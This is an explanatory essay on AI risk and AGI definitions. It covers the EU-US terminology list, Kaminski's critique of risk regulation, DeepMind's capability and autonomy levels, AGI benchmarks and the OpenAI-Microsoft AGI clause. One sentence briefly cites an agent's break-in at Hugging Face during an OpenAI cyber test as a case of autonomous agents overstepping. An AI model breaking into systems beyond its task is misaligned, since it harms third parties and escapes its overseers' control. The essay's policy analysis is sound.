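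A system can also have a low legal rating but a high risk by NIST's definition. The German regulator gives spam filters as an example of AI with no particular risks. If a clinic's spam filter deleted patients' messages about chest pain, it would probably keep its low legal rating, but a NIST-style assessment could rate it as very dangerous. If both ratings were recorded, the clinic could see that complying with the AI Act was not enough.

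This seems right for law, but "three verdicts" makes the results sound more independent than they are. NIST and ISO provide methods and let the company decide how much risk it will accept, so the company reaches two of the verdicts itself. Dhiman also offers little guidance on what to do when those two disagree and the law doesn't address the issue. The taxonomy is a conceptual proposal, illustrated with a medical tool and a credit-scoring tool. Dhiman leaves testing whether it reduces duplicated effort in real companies to future work.

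### The joint EU-US list of terms

The EU and the United States also drew up a shared list of AI terms, through an expert group of the Trade and Technology Council, their former forum for coordinating trade and technology policy. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued US-EU Trade and Technology Council joint statement* dates the first version to a ministerial meeting on 31 May 2023.

The first edition of the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence* defined 65 terms. Experts chose terms by asking whether each was essential to understanding a risk-based approach to AI, and whether defining it would help the two sides cooperate. The document left another 41 terms undefined and listed them as "pending", because legislators or other official bodies on either side were still working on them. "Risk" was among the 41, as were "harm", "incident",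 "misuse" and "artificial intelligence".

The document is itself a crosswalk, with columns for the European definition, the American definition and the final one. The experts reached agreement in several ways:

- For "reliability", they took the European definition, under which a system behaves as expected even with unfamiliar inputs. The American one was about how close repeated estimates are to each other.
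- For "safety", they took the text in the American column, which came from an international standard and concerns danger to life, health, property or the environment. The European column had a definition by American AI researchers about accidents in machine learning.
- For "trustworthy AI", they put the EU's three components and NIST's seven characteristics one after the other.

The agreed definition of "safety" affected the argument over what AI safety covers. Under that definition, a hiring tool that rejects older people is not obviously unsafe, though it may well be untrustworthy. The definition of "trustworthy AI" combined both sides' versions instead of choosing between them. Terms such as "structured data" were easier to agree on because little depended on them.

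The experts loosely based their definition of "standard" on the work of Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star, the sociologist who helped develop the idea of boundary objects. Under this definition, standards result from negotiation and are "difficult to change". The list did not turn out to be a standard, and it was not difficult to change.

The European Commission (2023) invited public comments until 24 November, as did NIST. The EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council had 34 contributions to consider for the second edition, in April 2024. The experts amended 24 definitions and added 13. They discarded comments on pending terms, so any request to define risk had no effect. Nobody commented on 24 of the original terms, which the experts took as evidence of "an emerging consensus", though with so few contributions it could equally have been a lack of interest.

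Four of the 13 new terms had been pending in 2023. They included "AI system", with a definition from the OECD, and "training data" and "deepfake", with definitions from the AI Act. "Risk" and "harm" were still missing. The AI Act, which the experts were already using, defined risk, but NIST's definition was broader, and adopting either would have meant choosing it over the other.

The White House's *U.S.-EU Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (2024) records the meeting in Leuven, Belgium, for which the experts prepared the second edition. Science Business reported suggestions that the meeting could be the council's last because Donald Trump might return to the presidency. Trump did return, and he revoked the Biden order on AI, which had promoted NIST's framework. He later asked for a definition of "super intelligence", which may not match the experts' agreed definition of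 an AI system.

The White House statement is now on an archived site, but American administrations routinely archive their predecessors' pages, so this is weak evidence of a change in policy. Comparing the list with NIST's framework is more informative. The framework remained in force, and NIST is now revising it. Companies had built it into their work, and American agencies referred to it. The list explicitly did not aim at "complete harmonisation", and no company or official had to use it to make a decision, so little stopped when it lost political support.

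### Policy choices in technical form

Even with a shared definition of risk, people would still have to decide whether to judge the hiring tool by its overall improvement or by how it treats older applicants. An engineer who reports only overall accuracy has chosen the first standard, perhaps without noticing.

Kaminski's main objection to risk regulation is that it can hide such choices. She borrows the term "science charade" from the legal scholar Wendy Wagner, who used it for policy decisions that experts present as technical ones. For example, regulators of chemicals in food chose a safety factor of 100 when applying the results of animal experiments to people. The figure looked scientific but reflected a judgement about how careful to be. Outsiders find such judgements hard to challenge because they can't easily see where the science stops.

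Kaminski argues that AI makes the problem worse because people disagree about what the harms are. Some people think fairness requires an employer to treat every applicant the same way. Others think identical treatment can preserve an existing disadvantage, and that a fair employer would correct for it. The draft AI Act that Kaminski examined required developers to test systems against metrics and thresholds set in advance, and left much of the detail to private standards bodies. A committee that chooses the metric for a hiring tool therefore also chooses between these views of fairness.

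Kaminski has a further objection that applies even when the measurements are good. Risk regulation usually assumes that people will use a technology and that the task is to fix it. A company can follow every step of NIST's framework for the hiring tool without seriously asking whether software should score applicants at all. The AI Act bans some uses outright, but not hiring tools.

Supporters of common procedures can reply that regulators and companies have to act before anyone settles these arguments. Kaminski accepts much of their case. A rejected applicant may never learn that software was involved, and would struggle to prove in court what it did. Rules that apply before release can prevent harm to thousands of people who would never sue. She wants to keep risk regulation and add other tools to it, such as licensing, individual rights and liability.

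The reply resembles Sunstein's account of the US Sentencing Commission, whose members agreed on guidelines without agreeing on a theory of punishment. People with opposite views of fairness can agree that the hiring company should test its tool by age, keep the results and let a recruiter overrule the tool. They can argue about the figures of 40 and 80 only if someone has collected them.

But the argument works much better for collecting evidence than for deciding who passes. Someone must decide whether a 40% error rate for older applicants is acceptable. If the committee writing a harmonised standard under Article 40 included a limit, it would be making policy with legal effect, and if it didn't, each developer would set its own. Kaminski doubts that companies will reduce risks on the public's behalf when they do most of the work internally, and under the Act developers of hiring tools generally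 check their own compliance.

Either way, whoever sets the limit could publish the alternatives they rejected and the number of people each would have affected. This would show that they had made a choice, though it would not end the disagreement about fairness. Kaminski also criticised the draft Act for giving no rights to people affected by AI systems. The final Act gives a rejected applicant a right to an explanation of the tool's role in the decision, but the explanation need not include the tool's error rate for people of the applicant's age.

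## Levels of AGI and the AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no settled definition. The term usually means an AI system that can do most of what people can do with their minds, but people disagree about which tasks count, which people to compare it with and how well it has to perform. Even so, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended for years on whether OpenAI had built AGI.

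Two people could agree on everything ChatGPT can do and still disagree about whether AGI exists, because definitions of the term differ. Mark Gubrud used it in 1997, in an article on military technology, for systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed. Shane Legg, later a founder of DeepMind, came up with the term independently in 2001 and meant a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can. OpenAI's charter applies the term to "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that chatbots such as ChatGPT were already AGI because they could handle a wide range of subjects and tasks.

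### Google DeepMind's levels

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) reviewed nine definitions of AGI in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* and proposed a ranked scale instead of a single threshold. They rate a system's performance against that of adults who have the relevant skill, so they would compare its written English only with that of people fluent in English. They also classify systems as narrow or general.

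| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | | Calculator | Online marketplaces where people do the tasks |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | None |
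| 4: Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile | The chess computer Deep Blue | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

The scale rates systems only by their abilities, so a system can qualify as AGI without consciousness, a body or users. Morris and colleagues also place rival definitions of AGI on the scale, with Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's at level 1, Legg's at level 2 and OpenAI's at level 4. People who disagreed about whether ChatGPT was AGI could therefore still agree that it was "Emerging AGI".

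A second scale describes how much a person leaves to the system. At autonomy level 0 the person does everything.

| Autonomy level | Division of work | Capability that would probably make it practical | Examples of new risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Tool | A person controls the task and automates small parts | Competent narrow AI | Loss of skills; disruption of established industries |
| 2: Consultant | AI does substantial work when asked | Expert narrow AI or Emerging AGI | Too much trust; radicalisation; targeted manipulation |
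| 3: Collaborator | A person and AI work as equals | Expert narrow AI or Competent AGI | Attachment to AI as if it were human; rapid social change |
| 4: Expert | AI leads and a person gives guidance | Expert AGI | Mass loss of jobs; widespread ennui |
| 5: Agent | AI acts on its own | Exceptional AGI or superintelligence | Misaligned goals; concentration of power |

The two scales are separate because greater capability makes more autonomy possible but doesn't require it. For example, a school could ban even a superhuman system from its exams. Risk depends on both scales, and Morris and colleagues want people to consider them together.

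Companies let agents work alone before reaching Exceptional AGI, as the break-in at Hugging Face during OpenAI's cyber test showed. Morris and colleagues assume that a true level 5 agent acts as people intend and knows when to consult them, so they could reply that these earlier agents were not ready for that role. But a regulator who expected the risks of autonomy to arrive only with near-superhuman performance would have been unprepared.

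### What the driving levels did for cars

Morris and colleagues hoped in their original abstract that the scale would be as useful as the levels of driving automation, which the engineering body SAE International numbers from 0 to 5. At level 2 the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road. At level 3 it drives itself in limited conditions, but the driver must take over on request. A level 4 car needs no such help within its limits, and a level 5 car can drive anywhere a person could.

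The levels of driving automation gave regulators a ready-made vocabulary. The US road safety agency adopted them in 2016, and California's permits for testing autonomous cars apply from level 3 upwards. The levels also gave carmakers a clear boundary between systems that a driver supervises and systems that need a permit.

The boundary also gave carmakers a reason to stay below it. In 2020 Tesla told California's regulator that the software it sold as "Full Self-Driving" was a level 2 system. Tesla could therefore let customers use it on public roads without a testing permit, even though its name suggested a much higher level of automation. At other companies, an improved supervised system still counted as level 2, and some began advertising "level 2+", which isn't in the standard.

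DeepMind's performance levels are harder to assign than the driving levels. Assigning one requires testing a system on a large set of tasks, and Morris and colleagues did not propose such a set. The driving levels are much closer to DeepMind's autonomy levels, because they describe how a car and its driver share the work, which a manufacturer largely decides when it designs the car.

### Rating GPT-5.5

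Rating OpenAI's GPT-5.5 requires considerable judgement. The model sometimes completed the simulated network attack that Anterola and colleagues chose for their cyber floor. Most adults couldn't do this, but the scale compares a system with people who have the skill, so a rater would need to know how often a typical professional hacker succeeds. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* also examined the model's failures at some unfamiliar computer games designed to require planning and adaptation.

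Suppose, with invented numbers, that GPT-5.5 matched the median skilled adult on 80 of 100 tasks, and that most of the other 20 involved learning something new. Morris and colleagues suggest several ways to rate such a system:

- They write that a system which passes a majority of the tasks can be assumed to have reached the level for practical purposes. GPT-5.5 would be Competent AGI.
- They also expect the required share to be "a very high percentage", and mention 90% as a possible rule. GPT-5.5 would still be Emerging AGI.
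- They call the ability to learn new skills essential to generality. A rater could refuse the higher level for that reason alone, whatever the total.

Morris and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of tasks and the pass mark are open questions. Two careful raters could therefore agree on every test result and still place a model at different levels.

DeepMind's split between narrow and general is also crude. A system that could do half the work in an office would fit neither category well. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel objected to the split and proposed five levels of generality instead of two.

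Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT as Emerging AGI, and as Competent only for some tasks, such as short essays. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) misreports these ratings, stating that they classed the systems of 2023 as "Competent" narrow AI and outside AGI altogether.

OpenAI's five-level scale differs from DeepMind's. Fortune (2024) described OpenAI's level 4 as AI that helps with inventions, whereas DeepMind's level 4 requires performance at the 99th percentile. An investor who heard that a model had reached "level 4" would need to ask which scale the speaker meant.

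### Later attempts at measurement

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It adapts tests from a theory of human abilities based on more than a century of intelligence testing. Ten abilities, including reasoning, memory and vision, each make up 10% of the total score, and a system that scores 100% counts as AGI. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. The project's website lists no newer models, so these scores are a poor guide to the systems of late 2026.

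GPT-5 received full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total score can hide such a gap. A system that scored 90% overall but zero for memory storage would have a form of "amnesia", so they recommend publishing all ten scores.

The method of averaging matters a great deal too. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) recalculates the scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together and takes a root, so that one very weak ability pulls down the whole result. On general knowledge, GPT-4 had full marks in four subjects and zero in culture:

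ordinary average: (100 + 100 + 100 + 100 + 0) / 5 = 80

geometric mean, as published: 6.3

A true geometric mean would be zero, because anything multiplied by zero is zero. The published 6.3 implies that about a millionth of full marks replaced the zero. Using a hundredth of full marks instead would have given about 40. The geometric mean penalises a serious weakness, as it should, but here an arbitrary choice determines the size of the penalty.

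In March 2026, Google DeepMind returned to the problem with *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, in which Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) divide cognition into ten faculties, from perception and attention to social cognition. They propose testing a system on private tasks it could not have seen in training, giving the same tasks to a large sample of people, and then plotting where the system falls among those people on each faculty. They have not scored any real system, but illustrate the method with three hypothetical ones. They say that good tests are still missing for learning, attention, social cognition and a system's knowledge of its own thinking.

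Three of the researchers, including Legg, also worked on the company's 2023 scale, which compared models with skilled adults. The new baseline is a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. A model that knew more medicine than most people in that sample but less than most doctors would therefore be above the median on the new baseline and below it on the 2023 scale.

Burnell and colleagues also want to test whole systems, including their built-in tools. People use the systems this way, but one that searches the web could pass a history test without remembering any history. They suggest that the people it is compared with should at least have the same tools.

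### The clause

When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". The earliest contracts gave Microsoft no interest in anything that came after AGI, according to Piedmont Exedra's (2026) report on Elon Musk's lawsuit against the two companies. This deal let OpenAI raise money from its current technology while its non-profit parent kept control of the technology that mattered most to its mission, and it let Microsoft sell products straight away. The companies didn't have to agree on how close AGI was, much as Galison's traders can swap goods that mean different things to each of them.

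OpenAI's board alone had the power to declare AGI, as TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* explains. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft worried about a premature declaration. OpenAI could use one to change or end Microsoft's rights.

The charter's definition was little help in settling such a dispute, and journalists reported it inconsistently. The charter refers to systems that outperform humans at *most work*, while the Daily Star's *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* describes systems that outperform *most humans* at work. A system that beat everyone at 60% of jobs and failed at the rest could meet the first test and fail the second. Fortune's version covers only "cognitive tasks", which leaves out jobs such as plumbing and nursing.

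OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed in 2023 on a financial test for AGI, under which OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. Willison (2026) quotes a summary of the reporting by The Information, a technology news site, in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*.

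The profit test is an odd definition of intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent. The test makes more sense as a contract term, because Microsoft would keep its rights until OpenAI could pay its early investors in full. But the parties could still dispute whether OpenAI had met it, since it concerned the *ability* to generate profits, which somebody would have to forecast.

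In January 2023, Microsoft's president projected a $92 billion return on a total investment of $13 billion, according to GeekWire. Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion in revenue from its arrangements with OpenAI in the year to June 2026, as Prior (2026) reported in the Foreign Policy Journal.

### From a declaration to a date

On 28 October 2025 the companies changed their terms so that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (OpenAI, 2025). Microsoft's rights to models and products would last until 2032, even after AGI. Its exclusive rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue would still depend on AGI. Its access to confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first.

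The panel protected Microsoft against a hasty declaration of AGI, but it did not settle what AGI meant. The companies had not disclosed the panel's members or criteria, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI*, and their chief executives, Sam Altman and Satya Nadella, made clear in a joint podcast that they had no shared definition. The clause was not a counterfeit boundary object, because both sides knew they disagreed. Their lawyers could plan for a dispute, though the panel would still have had to choose a definition with billions of dollars at stake.

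Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue was 20%. If that revenue were $50 billion a year, moving the date of AGI by one year would be worth $10 billion to one company or the other. With that much money at stake, few experts could expect both companies to accept their reading of "most economically valuable work".

OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement on 27 February 2026 that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged (OpenAI, 2026). Two months later they amended the agreement. Revenue payments would now continue until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap (OpenAI, 2026), which a report cited by GeekWire put at $38 billion. Microsoft would keep its licence until 2032 but lose its exclusivity.

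Willison and the analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2026) both concluded that the AGI condition was gone. They are clearly right about the revenue share, for which the companies replaced AGI with a date and a sum of money that an accountant can check. But the announcement doesn't mention AGI or Microsoft's access to research methods, so outsiders can't tell whether the panel still has any role in that access.

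The original clause denied Microsoft rights to AGI, in keeping with the non-profit's mission to benefit all of humanity. The 2025 terms gave Microsoft rights to models built after AGI, subject to "appropriate safety guardrails". The public was never a party to these negotiations, so people who had relied on the earlier restriction had no say in its removal.

### Is the term worth keeping?

The Decoder reported that Altman called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025, a couple of months before he signed a deal that depended on the term. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) argues against organising research around the idea at all. It lists many competing definitions, including one that requires an AI to surpass the smartest humans at every cognitive skill. A laboratory could have met Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition years ago and still be far from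 meeting that one.

Morris and colleagues think the concept of AGI is worth repairing because people already use it to state goals, predict progress and discuss extreme risks. OpenAI's contracts with Microsoft partly support this view. OpenAI's non-profit, which feared the misuse of AGI, and Microsoft, which wanted products to sell, worked together for years partly because they could postpone defining AGI. This worked while AGI seemed distant. As the models improved and the payments grew, the companies first added a third party to judge whether AGI had been reached, and then stopped making the revenue share depend on it.

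A shared scale also involves choices about what matters. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) calls the search for a common language about AGI "seemingly neutral". Morris and colleagues want to test AI on tasks that people value, so someone has to decide, for example, whether comforting a child counts as much as writing code.

Risk policy can mostly do without the term "AGI". Hendrycks and colleagues separate AGI from "Pandemic AI", which could create a dangerous pathogen, and "Cyberwarfare AI", which could attack critical infrastructure, and note that such systems may arrive before or after AGI. A model that falls short of AGI because it forgets every conversation might still help someone attack a power grid. Company thresholds for specific dangers already work this way. When OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra, it had to judge the model's hacking ability but did not have to decide whether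 it was an AGI.

Specific thresholds, however, cover only the dangers somebody has thought of. A system that improves at almost everything may create problems that are on no list, and some effects depend on how many kinds of task it can do. A government could help accountants find other work if AI became better than most of them, but there would be much less other work to find if AI became better than most people at nearly every office job in the same few years. An employment ministry therefore has good reason to track how many kinds of task AI can do and how well, but it would learn more from a regularly updated profile of AI's abilities than from an announcement that AGI had arrived.
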